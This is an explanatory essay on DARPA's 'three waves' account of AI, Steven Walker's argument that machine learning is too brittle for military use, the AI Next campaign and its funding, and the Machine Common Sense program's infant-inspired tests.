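# Steven H. Walker on "third wave" AI and the limits of machine learning

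## DARPA's three waves of AI, 2015 to 2017

"Third wave" AI refers to systems that would understand the context they work in, adapt when it changes and explain their conclusions. The term comes from a scheme that officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used to sort AI into three waves. First-wave programs follow rules that experts write by hand. Second-wave programs find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, which is what most people now mean by machine learning. Steven H. Walker, who directed DARPA from November 2017 to January 2020, relied on this scheme in arguing that machine learning alone was too brittle for military use. The computer scientist John Launchbury invented the scheme in 2015, and Arati Prabhakar, Walker's predecessor as director, was presenting it in public by 2016.

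President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent technological surprise and to create it. The agency pays companies, universities and military laboratories to do the research. DARPA (2017) reported about 210 government employees, half of them program managers, and a yearly budget of $2.89 billion. The managers stay only a few years. According to DARPA (2016), they propose programs and the leadership decides whether to fund them. In *The DARPA Model*, a former manager recalls arriving with a loose charter to apply machine learning to robots and spending six months on field tests before proposing anything. Walker, an aerospace engineer, was a program manager from 2002 to 2006, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Dr. Steven H. Walker*, and started the $500 million Falcon program on hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). After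 working for the Air Force, Walker became Prabhakar's deputy in October 2012, acting director in January 2017 and director that November. According to Erwin's report for SpaceNews, Walker's last day at DARPA was 10 January 2020, and Walker's first day as chief technology officer of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin was 13 January.

### Four abilities, three waves

Launchbury came to DARPA in 2014 from Galois, a software company he had founded, and took charge of its Information Innovation Office the next year. He set out the scheme most fully in a talk that DARPA released as a video in early 2017. The text is in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. Launchbury treats intelligence as an ability to process information and divides it into four abilities. Prabhakar's slides on the same scheme, *Powerful But Limited*, describe perceiving as taking in rich and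 subtle information, learning as something that happens within an environment, abstracting as creating new meanings, and reasoning as a way to plan and decide. Both officials rated each wave on each ability.

| | First wave: handcrafted knowledge | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the knowledge | Experts write rules | Engineers build a statistical model and train it on data | The system builds models that explain what it observes |
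| Perceiving | Very weak | Strong | Hoped for, by way of the model |
| Learning | None | Strong, given enough data | Hoped for, from few examples |
| Abstracting | None | No new ability | Perhaps, later |
| Reasoning | Strong on narrow problems | Minimal | Hoped for |
| Example | TurboTax, the tax software | Face recognition | Reading handwriting with a model of the moving hand |

TurboTax shows the first wave's strengths and limits. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to each person's figures. It can process a wage form, but it cannot perceive the world or improve with practice. DARPA had encountered the same weakness in 2004, when it held a race for self-driving vehicles over some 140 miles of desert dirt track in California and Nevada. No entrant got further than eight miles. The vehicles could follow their satellite waypoints but could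 not tell a rock from a shadow. Five vehicles finished a year later, and Launchbury credited the change to machine learning. He still saw value in rule-based programs, which had just done well in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in finding flaws in software.

These ratings are informed judgements about typical systems of the time, and neither Launchbury nor Prabhakar offered a test for them. "Abstracting" is the least clearly defined of the four. For Launchbury it meant applying knowledge from one level or domain to another. Opus Research, an analyst firm that summarised the video for chatbot makers, took it to mean adapting to new situations and understanding context. Whether a later system can abstract depends a good deal on which definition is used.

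### How a second-wave system learns

Training starts with examples. To teach a network to recognise pets, in the illustration from Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers collect photographs of dogs, cats and rabbits and label each one. The network consists of layers of simple computing units, or nodes. Each node in the first layer takes the brightness of one small piece of the photograph. A node further along takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

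output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the w's are the weights, and b is one more adjustable number. The last layer has one node for each kind of animal, and the node with the highest output gives the answer.

The weights begin at random, so the first answers are useless. After each photograph, the training algorithm compares the answer with the label, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Engineers call this backpropagation. Launchbury, who described neural networks as "spreadsheets on steroids", put the number of repetitions at 50,000 or 100,000. Nobody writes down what a rabbit looks like, but the finished network can label many photographs that were not in the training set.

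Launchbury explained the success of neural networks with geometry. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a single point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Almost every point in that space is meaningless speckle. According to the manifold hypothesis, the data people care about lie in thin clumps, or manifolds, each corresponding to a different thing. One holds pictures of Launchbury's face, for example, and another holds pictures of his son's. To recognise a face, the network has to separate the clumps, which is hard because they wind around each other. Launchbury's drawing shows the problem in two dimensions, with two interlocked spirals that no straight line can divide. Each layer of the network stretches and squashes the surface on which the spirals lie (the weights do the stretching, the curve f the squashing), until a simple cut can separate them.

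### "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable"

Launchbury's phrase follows fairly directly from the geometry. Training reduces error over the whole collection of examples, so it puts the cut in a good place for most points near the clumps, and the average score is high. But the procedure doesn't check whether any single answer makes sense. A photograph far from anything in the training data still falls on one side of the cut and gets that side's label.

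At an Atlantic Council conference in May 2016, described in Breaking Defense's *Jammers Not Terminators* (2016), Prabhakar showed two photographs captioned by an AI system. The system correctly captioned the first, of a construction worker in an orange vest by the road. The second showed a fat-cheeked baby clutching a toothbrush, which the system captioned "a young boy is holding a baseball bat". When such systems fail, Prabhakar said, "they're wrong in ways that no human would ever be", and she called this a critically important caution about where to use them. Neither she nor Launchbury, who reused the picture, explained the mistake. A likely explanation is that the training photographs included many boys with bats and few babies with toothbrushes, so a small child gripping a long thin object more closely resembled the boys with bats. The network lacked the knowledge that would let a person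 rule out a bat from the object's size and the child's age.

A single wrong caption is weak evidence because it doesn't establish an error rate. Breaking Defense extended the example to war, describing an armed robot that mistakes a civilian's broom for a rifle, but conceded that experienced soldiers have made the same mistake. The example still illustrates a difference in where errors occur. People mostly misjudge scenes that are dark, distant or confusing, and a commander can allow for that. A second-wave system may also fail on a clear photograph of a baby, and its good average accuracy doesn't show which photographs it will get wrong.

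Launchbury added two failures with different causes. In one, an engineer studied a vision system's calculations and designed a faint distortion for a photograph of a panda. The picture looked unchanged to people, but the system now labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. This kind of failure requires an adversary, which a military agency has to assume it will have. The other was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from the Twitter users it talked to. They fed it abuse, it became abusive, and Microsoft withdrew it after 24 hours. More photographs of toothbrushes might fix the captioning error, but they wouldn't help with Tay, which failed because of the data it learned from.

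DARPA still saw uses for machine learning. Prabhakar wanted more of it in radio jamming, where aircrews waited months or years for a countermeasure to an unfamiliar enemy signal. Humans also have no initial advantage over machines in this field, because they cannot perceive radio waves.

### What the third wave was to add

Prabhakar said in May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that machines in the new wave would explain their limitations to people, understand causation as well as correlation, and apply what they had learned in one domain to others. Launchbury reduced this to the single requirement that a system should build "explanatory" models of real-world phenomena and use them to perceive and reason.

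His better example is handwriting. A second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 samples to become good at reading digits, whereas a child needs one or two of each. Launchbury's alternative begins with a model of how a hand moves across a page. The engineer shows the system how to form a zero, a one, a two and so on. Given a new image, the system works out which movement would have produced the closest match, for example whether the marks look more like those of a four or a nine. It needs fewer examples because of the model. A second-wave network has to learn from raw pixels that a slanted seven and an upright seven are the same digit, while a system with a model of the hand has that information from the start, because nearly the same movement produces both. It only has to learn which movement goes with which digit.

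The method's weakness is that people supply the model in the example, which puts back some of the first wave's handcrafted knowledge in a more flexible form. Launchbury was open about this. He wanted to combine the first two waves, expected that systems would over time learn how to structure their own models, and said that a great deal of work remained. Handwriting is also an easy case because everyone knows how ink gets onto paper, while the equivalent for a street scene is much less obvious. *Third Wave AI*, on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, argued that if nobody knows how humans recognize things in ways they can explain, it is unclear what a third wave could be built from.

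Launchbury's other example concerns explanation in the everyday sense. When a second-wave system labels a picture a cat, the only reason it can accurately give is that "cat" had the highest probability. He would prefer it to cite the ears, paws and fur. Giving such reasons is a different achievement from the handwriting model, though he called both "explanatory". A program could list plausible features without modeling how cats come to look as they do, or have an excellent model but no way to put it into words. According to the blog, requiring machines to give reasons people can follow might also exclude methods that work but are too intricate for a human mind, as some computer chess strategies already seem to be.

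Neither example shows contextual adaptation, the feature that gave the third wave its name, because the situation doesn't change while the system reads a digit or labels a cat. Prabhakar's slides mention systems that learn and reason "as they encounter new tasks and situations", but only as a goal.

### A history or a filing system

Conscious Entities also objected to the scheme as history, calling it "a bit of a rhetorical trick". It argued that the scheme reduces a history of disputes to two tidy stages and omits the dead ends and the "winters", when hopes for AI collapsed. This makes a third stage look like the natural next step, so people ask when it will arrive instead of whether it will.

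Neural networks existed decades before the dates DARPA and the White House gave for the second wave. A timeline from MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates a computer simulation of neural networks to 1957. In 1985 DARPA paid two teams to build self-driving vehicles that used neural networks to find the edge of the road, though leaves and muddy tyre tracks easily confused them. Walker's deputy director, Highnam (2018), dated the first wave from the 1960s to the 1980s and the second from the 1990s in the slides *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In October 2016 a White House body, the National Science and Technology Council, had adopted the waves in its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. It dated the second wave from the 2000s, but noted a few pages later that neural networks went back to the 1960s. The main change between the early neural networks and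 the second wave was in the supply of data and computing power.

According to Galois' *John Launchbury* (2023), published when he returned to the scheme after ChatGPT, Launchbury devised the three waves to make sense of the new burst of machine learning and to put his DARPA office's research portfolio into context. He was not writing a history, so the age of a technique hardly matters. An official deciding what to fund needs to know what each type of system can do and where it falls short, and the scheme can show this even though all the types exist side by side. DARPA staff did use the waves in this way. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, Gunning used the same four abilities and three waves to introduce work on systems that can account for their outputs.

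This is a fair defence of the first two categories, which hold real systems. It is weaker for the third, which in 2016 held research programs and a few early results, so DARPA was classifying those programs by what it hoped they would achieve. Prabhakar's heading was "future third-wave AI technologies", and the council wrote of a "possible third wave". But the council also opened its account with "Since its beginnings AI research has advanced in three technology waves", a historical claim that was not yet true of the third. The scheme is also limited as a filing system, because calling a program second-wave records only that systems of its type had shown little reasoning and no abstraction up to then. It does not show that statistical learning could never acquire these abilities with more data, larger networks or different training, and Launchbury gave no argument in his talk that it could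 not.

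## What Walker argued as director, 2017 to 2019

Walker adopted the three-waves account of AI from Prabhakar and Launchbury, along with their complaint about unpredictable errors. In June 2017, as acting director, he told a cyber defence symposium in Baltimore that a lot of AI was "a black box". A neural network "spits out an answer and 90 percent of the time it's right", he said, but in the last 10 percent "sometimes it really screws up". The 90 percent was a round figure, not a measurement of a particular system. C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine*, which reported the speech, also mentioned Prabhakar's example of the baby with the toothbrush. Walker's remedy was Explainable AI, a DARPA program in which psychologists would help determine what a person needs to know about a machine's reasoning before relying on it.

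On 1 March 2018 Walker, now director, made a broader complaint while answering questions from journalists who cover the Pentagon. He called second-wave systems "very brittle". They probably recognise images better than humans do, he said, but they tend to fail when new data come in, and "it doesn't take a lot to trick an AI system". A third-wave machine would understand its environment and adapt to changes in it. Existing systems, he said, "fail miserably at that". These quotations come from the Defense Writers Group transcript (2018), a rush version that carries a warning about errors and in which many of the questions are inaudible. Roll Call's *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts* (2018) and ExecutiveGov also reported the word "brittle", so the main point doesn't depend on the transcript's accuracy.

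Walker was describing two weaknesses, one to chance changes in conditions and the other to changes an enemy makes on purpose. A system that normally misreads one picture in ten might misread nearly all of them once an enemy has learned which pictures fool it.

Two weeks later, on 14 March, Walker appeared before a House subcommittee reviewing the Pentagon's research budget. He said machine learning "really should be called machine training" because people train a machine over a large data set to recognise patterns, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request* (2019). He then asked what happens when the environment changes and the data change with it: "Can it still give you a good answer?" The new name fits because training of this kind normally ends before the system is put to use, and what the system has learned doesn't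 change after that.

Walker gave the fullest version of his argument on 7 September 2018, at DARPA's 60th anniversary symposium, where he announced a research campaign called AI Next. In the launch release (DARPA, 2018), he said that machines lacked contextual reasoning, so their training "must cover every eventuality", which was "not only costly, but ultimately impossible".

### The "every eventuality" argument

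Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. A machine's training must cover every eventuality it will meet.
2. There is no limit to the eventualities.
3. Therefore training alone cannot be enough.

A simple calculation supports the second premise. Suppose that only 20 conditions matter to a self-driving truck, such as rain, darkness, roadworks or a cyclist, and that each is either present or absent. If they are independent, they can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576. Each further condition doubles the total, so 30 conditions give more than a billion combinations. At one new combination a minute, the truck would need about two years of non-stop driving to record every combination of 20 conditions, and more than 2,000 years for 30. Real roads are harder to cover, because rain varies in intensity and nobody can list every condition beforehand.

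The weak point is the first premise. It assumes that a system can handle only the situations its training covered. Walker never defended this assumption, and taken literally it is false even of simple statistical models. Suppose that each of the 20 conditions adds a fixed number of metres to the truck's stopping distance, whatever the other conditions are:

distance = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

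Here b is the distance on a clear, dry road, each x is 1 if its condition is present and 0 if not, and each w is the number of metres that condition adds. The formula has 21 unknown numbers, and 21 accurate test stops are enough to find them, one with no conditions present and one with each condition alone. If the conditions don't interact, the formula then gives the right distance for the other 1,048,555 combinations, none of which the truck has met. Some conditions do interact, as worn tyres matter little on a dry road but a great deal on a wet one. But giving every pair of conditions its own effect adds only 190 numbers, for a total of 211. Training would need all million combinations only if the distance for each one could not be predicted from the others.

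A huge number of eventualities is not in itself an obstacle to training, as one of Walker's own examples shows. In March 2018 he listed AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, as a second-wave system. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. AlphaGo had seen only a minuscule share of them and still played superbly in positions that were new to it.

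AlphaGo never faced a change in the rules, and the stopping formula doesn't help with a landslide if landslides were not among the 20 conditions. These examples suggest a more defensible premise, that a trained system's accuracy falls by an unpredictable amount as inputs move away from its training data. This is close to what Walker told the House subcommittee about changing environments. The premise supports a weaker conclusion, that training gives no guarantee outside the range it covered. That is reason enough not to let an image classifier control a weapon's trigger, but it doesn't show that more or different training could never produce a system that copes with new situations.

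To refute the stronger claim, researchers would have to train a system on data alone and show that it did about as well as a skilled person, without retraining, in many new situations. These situations would have to be devised after the training ended and differ in kind from anything in the training data. Researchers would also have to define "covered" beforehand. Otherwise a defender of the argument could answer every success by saying that the training must have covered that case, which would make the premise true by definition. The comparison with a person matters because no human driver has met every eventuality either.

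In May 2019 Walker applied the same arithmetic to testing. He told the Defense Writers Group (2019) that testing an autonomous vehicle the way the military tests other equipment would require "almost an infinite number" of test points. His deputy, Highnam, compared using a learning system in a slightly different way to prescribing a drug for a condition other than the one regulators approved it for. This is a good point, but it also counts against third-wave systems. A machine that keeps adapting in the field is harder to certify than a fixed one, because it will have changed since it passed the test.

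### Adaptation, explanation or partnership

The third wave was supposed to supply whatever training alone could not, and Walker and Highnam gave at least three accounts of what that was.

| Meaning of "third wave" | Where it appears | What might count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to context | Walker, 1 March and 7 September 2018 | Accuracy holds up when conditions change after training |
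| Explaining answers | Walker's written testimony, 14 March 2018; Highnam, May 2019 | Users get better at telling right answers from wrong ones |
| Partnership with humans | Highnam, March 2019; Walker, May 2019 | A person and a machine together do better than either alone |

Neither man set a test for the third wave as a whole, though individual programs had their own tests. The last column lists only the obvious candidates for an overall test.

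The meanings overlapped, and Walker used two of them on the afternoon of 14 March 2018. His spoken answers were about changing environments, while his written testimony, *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (2018), linked contextual reasoning to conveying to users "how and why specific decisions are made" and put Explainable AI at the centre of the effort. At the AI Next launch he spoke of recognising new situations and of turning computers from tools into "partners in problem-solving". By May 2019 he was defining the third wave as a matter of "how humans and machines become partners". Highnam, speaking a few minutes later, summed up the three waves as "Describe, Recognize and Explain".

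These abilities don't always occur together. A dog can adapt to a new house without explaining anything, and a program can give clear reasons for its answers but fail when the weather changes. Partnership is even vaguer, since people already work well with many machines that neither adapt nor explain. Even "context" was used broadly. Fox News' *DARPA launches massive new 3rd wave next gen artificial intelligence* gave an example of third-wave reasoning in which a program uses the surrounding words to tell "principal" from "principle", which statistical spelling correctors had been doing since the 1990s.

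"We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet," Highnam said in May 2019, while explaining why DARPA was making many small, quick research grants. That is a respectable position for an agency that funds basic research, but it makes Walker's forecast hard to test. He predicted that machine learning would fall short and that a different kind of system would be necessary, but he gave no date, and there was no agreed description of that system. If a trained network learned to adapt, observers could disagree about whether the second wave had overcome its limits or the third wave had arrived. If no such network appeared, DARPA could say that the third wave was still coming.

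John Everett, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, did offer a timetable. He told CNN at the launch that the agency could "accelerate two decades of progress into five years" (reprinted by War News Updates, 2018). The five years ended in September 2023, but without a measure of progress it is hard to tell whether he was right.

### What Walker concluded from it

In December 2018 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius interviewed Walker in public. *DARPA head on AI dangers* (pbokelly, 2018), a blog post, reproduces the main passage of the newspaper's report. Walker called AI "a very fragile capability" and thought researchers were "a long way off from a generalized AI, even in the third wave". A generalized AI would have something like a person's range of abilities. He said of the dangers of AI, "It's not one of those things that keeps me up at night".

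Others at the anniversary symposium agreed that AI had far to go. Ron Brachman, who had run DARPA's AI programs until 2005, said it would probably take a "gigantic Manhattan Project" to build a system with the competence of a three-year-old. But the fragility of AI systems in 2018 is evidence of how much was missing, not of how quickly researchers would supply it. DARPA had particular reason to distinguish between the two, because it hoped to fit two decades of progress into five years.

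The step from fragility to low danger is weaker. Fragility is a fair reason not to fear a machine that outwits its makers, because a program that a doctored photograph can fool is unlikely to do that. But fragility also makes accidents more likely. Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, also dismissed "Terminator" scenarios in March 2018, but he regarded poorly designed programs as the bigger threat, according to Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, told the Center for Public Integrity for *The Pentagon plans to spend $2 billion* that algorithms unable to adapt to "complex reality" might malfunction in unpredictable ways, which is more serious in a weapon than in a Google search.

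In the same answer to Ignatius, Walker said that in the Defense Department "we don't see machines doing anything by themselves", which helps explain his calm. If fragile systems only advise people, their mistakes do less harm. His reassurance therefore depended at least as much on military restraint as on the state of the technology. He argued for restraint in the Hertz Foundation's *5 Questions for DARPA Director Steve Walker* (2019), saying that the AI of the day "cannot and should not be trusted" to decide who lives and who dies.

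It is less clear whether he thought this rule should be permanent. In March 2018 he had said he didn't think the United States would "ever" put a machine in charge of a lethal decision, and he credited this to Pentagon policy. But the Pentagon's 2012 directive required appropriate human judgement over the use of force without banning autonomous weapons outright. In May 2019 he still wanted a human to make the decision, though he left open whether that human had to be on board. His remarks fit two possible reasons for the rule. It may have rested on the brittleness of machines, in which case it would lapse once somebody built one that wasn't brittle, as DARPA was trying to do, or on a moral objection that would hold however good the machine was.

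He also used the waves to answer a question about China. Eric Schmidt, who had recently stepped down as executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been warning that China could soon overtake the United States in AI. Walker said in March 2018 that he didn't know exactly what Schmidt had said, but that he would put the country's AI efforts "up against anybody at this point". His evidence was that DARPA had helped create the field, was applying second-wave methods where they made sense and was investing heavily in the third wave. He described only American efforts and didn't compare them with Chinese research. Even if Chinese networks were just as brittle, that would at most make the two countries equal. In the same session, however, he said that China was making "a pretty good play" in biology and had two or three times as many hypersonic test facilities as the United States.

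The argument was also useful to DARPA. Technology companies were already investing heavily in machine learning, and if machine learning were sufficient on its own, a government agency would have less reason to fund AI research. Walker made the argument to the press just after DARPA had released a budget request of $3.44 billion, 8.5 percent above its previous one, and then to the legislators who were reviewing the request. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and AI was not the main item in the request, which sought 136 percent more for hypersonic missiles. But Walker's statements cite no experiments, and DARPA's interest in the argument is a reason to look for support from people with nothing to gain from it.

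### AI Next

The campaign of September 2018 funded research based on Walker's argument. Highnam, whom Walker credited with leading the campaign, described three lines of work in his Senate testimony, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019): making second-wave systems robust, applying them aggressively, and creating third-wave systems.

Robustness included getting a system to detect when it was operating outside the conditions it was trained for. Highnam's example in May 2019 was a machine that could report how well it should perform in the context it was trained for, and warn its users to expect worse elsewhere. DARPA was also looking for ways to train systems on far fewer labelled examples. That addresses the "costly" part of Walker's complaint but not the "impossible" part, because training on fewer examples doesn't by itself prepare a system for situations nobody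 foresaw. The applications included checking people for security clearances in a week and approving new software for military use in a day. Only the third line of work depended on Walker's conclusion that something beyond machine learning was necessary, so the other two would have been worth funding even if he was wrong.

Reports of the total differed. DARPA promised "more than $2 billion in new and existing programs" in its release. Walker called the initiative a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" in his speech and said it included all of the agency's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. *Defense Department pledges billions toward artificial intelligence research* (Harwell, 2018) reported "up to $2 billion" for new programs and quoted think-tank analyst Gregory C. Allen calling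 the announcement "a massive deal".

DARPA could have kept its AI Next funding promise without increasing its AI spending. Cornillie, in *Can Pentagon Bridge Artificial Intelligence’s ‘Valley of Death’?*, pointed out that the agency already expected to spend $448 million on AI research in fiscal 2019, and five years at that rate come to $2.24 billion. Cornillie concluded that AI Next "more or less reflects continuity", and Highnam similarly told the Senate that it was "simply a continuing part" of DARPA's historic investment. The main growth had come earlier, with a rise of almost half from $307 million in fiscal 2017 to the $448 million expected for 2019.

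The newest element was the Artificial Intelligence Exploration program, which DARPA had announced in July 2018. DARPA would post a topic, choose the winners and have them working within about three months, on grants of up to $1 million. The researchers then had 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible. Topics ranged from building the laws of physics into AI systems to electrodes that recalibrate themselves as scar tissue forms around them. Highnam pointed out that a student could join a proposal and see it funded before finishing a master's degree, which is unusual in government contracting. He described the grants as a way to find out where the large third-wave programs should go. By May 2019 the grants totaled about $50 million, or 2.5 percent of a $2 billion campaign.

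## Machine Common Sense and the programs around it, 2018 to 2024

DARPA presented Explainable AI and Lifelong Learning Machines as steps beyond the second wave, but both predated AI Next. Walker was promoting Explainable AI in June 2017, fifteen months before he launched the campaign, and DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines the same year. Machine Common Sense (MCS), a program to give machines the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, came after the launch. DARPA called for proposals on 19 October 2018, six weeks after Walker's speech, and Route Fifty's *Can common sense be built into AI?* (2018) described the program as part of AI Next.

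MCS probably didn't originate with the speech, though. Walker told the Defense Writers Group in May 2019 that "DARPA's a bottom-up place", where the ideas come from program managers, and a DARPA speaker in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* called them "very bottom-up-driven". The call for proposals, DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), also suggests an earlier origin. DARPA already had a partner, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with one of five sets of test questions finished and the other four in development, which would have been a lot to arrange in the six weeks since the speech.

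Walker more likely influenced the programs by approving them and giving them a shared justification. A director who thought machine learning was sufficient might have turned MCS down. The AI Next campaign may also have sped some programs up. Highnam said in May 2019 that DARPA had opened ten AI programs to proposals since AI Next launched, but he didn't say which would have gone ahead anyway. The complaint about brittleness was widespread at the agency in any case. Howard Shrobe, who later managed MCS, said in Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids* that it inspired the program.

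The two older programs addressed different parts of Walker's complaint. Explainable AI aimed to build learning systems that could explain their decisions without losing accuracy, but Highnam listed no results when he described it to the Senate in March 2019. Lifelong Learning Machines was meant to let a system keep learning while in use. Ordinary continued training causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task changes the weights a network needs for an old one. Researchers looked for ways to prevent this, partly by studying how animals learn. The one early result Highnam mentioned was progress in training a neural network to reproduce itself, a much more limited ability than adapting to a changing battlefield.

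### The case for common sense

Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, used Wikipedia's definition of common sense as the basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things that nearly everyone shares. He divided it into an understanding of how objects behave and why people act as they do, and the ordinary facts an adult knows. Common sense lets people answer at once whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, and recognize that in "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York" the speaker was the one flying.

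Gunning argued that without this knowledge a machine cannot behave reasonably in unforeseen situations, so developers have to train or program it "for every situation". This is very close to Walker's phrase "every eventuality". But Walker concluded that training could never be enough, while Gunning thought that machine learning might supply the missing knowledge.

Researchers had been trying to give machines common sense since the 1950s. The largest hand-built attempt was Cyc, a 35-year effort to write it down as logical statements. Gunning called such systems brittle, the word Walker used for machine learning, because their all-or-nothing symbols never quite matched human concepts. A later system, NELL, had been extracting statements from the Web continuously since January 2010 and had collected 120 million of them, such as that the Maple Leafs won the Stanley Cup. It could look up answers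 but could not reason much beyond them. Gunning thought both systems lacked concepts rooted in perception and movement. A person who thinks of a door also has some memory of pushing one open, and can answer the elephant question by picturing the scene.

Most of his reasons for trying again came from the second wave. Neural networks could now represent words and images as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. They could also learn from unlabelled video by predicting what would happen next and checking the prediction against the following frames. Researchers at Facebook had used this method to teach a network to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. The other new resource was developmental psychology, which had mapped what infants understand at each age.

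Highnam went further, telling the Senate that "the real breakthrough" in AI would not come until machines acquired common sense. His example was a machine advising people in a war zone. It would need some idea of what each person already knew to judge when to speak, and if it kept interrupting to state the obvious, its users would soon switch it off. The example shows why common sense would be useful in a machine working with people, but not that every important advance in AI had to wait for it, and Highnam gave no other argument for that claim.

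It is possible to have one of the kinds of knowledge that Gunning listed without the others. An infant knows that a ball cannot pass through a wall but knows nothing about elephants, and a machine might have factual knowledge without a grasp of basic physics. DARPA allowed for this by pursuing the two kinds separately.

### An infant and a librarian

Teams on the first track were to build a system that learned from experience "like a child" and, by the end, matched an 18-month-old's understanding of objects, agents (anything that acts to reach a goal) and places. Teams on the second were to build one that read the Web "like a research librarian" and answered questions that an average American adult could answer. DARPA divided the work into three technical areas: the infant-like models, the tests for them, and the store of common knowledge. Teams could use handwritten rules, statistical learning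 or any mixture, so they did not have to abandon second-wave methods.

DARPA set three levels of performance for the infant track. At the lowest, prediction, a system had to flag impossible events. For experience learning, it had to learn the properties of a new object, agent or place. For problem solving, it had to use its knowledge to complete a task. The Web track had five sets of questions, covering everyday events described in words, events shown in pictures, the most likely explanation for a set of observations, the use of physical objects, and social behaviour. The institute kept the final test questions hidden and limited the number of attempts to prevent cheating.

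| End of year | Infant track: prediction | Infant track: experience learning | Infant track: problem solving | Web track: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | | | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

The infant-track percentages are shares of developmental milestones on which a system matched human performance. These targets are much more specific than anything Walker or Highnam offered for the third wave as a whole, but DARPA didn't intend to cut off teams mainly for missing them. The Web targets also depend on the form of the questions, since guessing scores 50 percent when there are two possible answers and 25 percent when there are four.

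### Testing a machine for surprise

Babies cannot describe what they expect, so psychologists show them an event that seems to break a rule of nature and measure whether they look at it for longer. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, adapted the method for machines in what was to be the first MCS evaluation. Their test of object permanence, the knowledge that things don't pop in and out of existence, works like this:

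1. A computer-generated film opens with either one object or two. A screen rises in front, then drops to reveal one object or two.
2. This gives a set of four films. In two of them the number stays the same (1→1 and 2→2), and in the other two it changes (1→2 and 2→1), which is impossible.
3. The machine, which has trained only on films of possible events, predicts what each later frame should look like. The worse its prediction, the lower the plausibility score P for that frame, and the film gets the score of its least plausible frame.
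4. The machine gets the set wrong if P(1→1) + P(2→2) is less than P(1→2) + P(2→1).

The possible pair and the impossible pair contain the same frames, joined differently. A machine that simply rates two objects as more plausible than one therefore gains no advantage, because that preference affects its ratings of both pairs equally.

When the change happened in plain view, the better of two neural networks got 7 percent of the sets wrong. When a screen hid the change, it got 52 percent wrong, no better than chance. It worked from two frames a third of a second apart, so it had no lasting record of what had gone behind the screen. Riochet and colleagues also showed the films to 540 people, who made errors 18 percent of the time with the change in view and 30 percent with it hidden. The people rated films singly, which is harder than comparing matched sets. On a measure that compared scores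 across all the films, the network's error rates were 37 percent with the change in view and 50 percent with it hidden. The network results show what two simple vision systems could do at the start of the program, before the MCS teams had built anything.

The program's evaluation team made the tests more varied. In 2022, Moore, Oakes and colleagues described eight such tasks in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* and expected about 40 by the program's end in 2024. In one, an object passes behind two screens in turn, and in the impossible version it never appears in the gap between them. The team varied the object's path, whether there were screens, and whether the machine had trained on that object, to see which feature caused a failure. The MCS systems did worse on possible scenes when screens hid the object part of the time. They also did worse when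 the object flew in an arc than when it slid in a straight line. Some systems coped better than others with unfamiliar objects, which was the ability that mattered most to Walker's argument.

All the systems also labeled scenes impossible too readily, which can make their accuracy on impossible scenes misleadingly high. A system that flagged 90 percent of impossible scenes but also 60 percent of normal ones would be right only 65 percent of the time over equal numbers of both. A robot that judged most ordinary scenes impossible would be useless. Moore and colleagues reported these patterns but not each team's scores, so their paper doesn't show whether any team reached DARPA's targets.

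A system that can spot an impossible event may also be unable to act on that knowledge. Babies look longer when an object seems to fall through a barrier, but even two-year-olds reach in the wrong place for a falling object that something has blocked. The evaluators therefore planned tasks for the later rounds in which the machine had to move through a simulated room and fetch a reward it had seen disappear from view.

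### Babies against neural networks

Another group of MCS researchers gave the same tests to babies and machines. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed 11-month-olds short animations over Zoom in which a simple shape, the agent, moved around a grid. In one task, the agent went to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects swapped places. A baby who thinks the agent wants that object should be surprised to see the agent go to the old place and find the other one.

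The babies looked longer at that outcome, in a first experiment with 24 babies and again in a second with 48. They also looked longer when an agent that had always taken the shortest route around obstacles took a needless detour after the obstacles were gone. They showed no reliable surprise on the other four tasks in the second experiment, including one in which the agent kept fetching a key it no longer needed.

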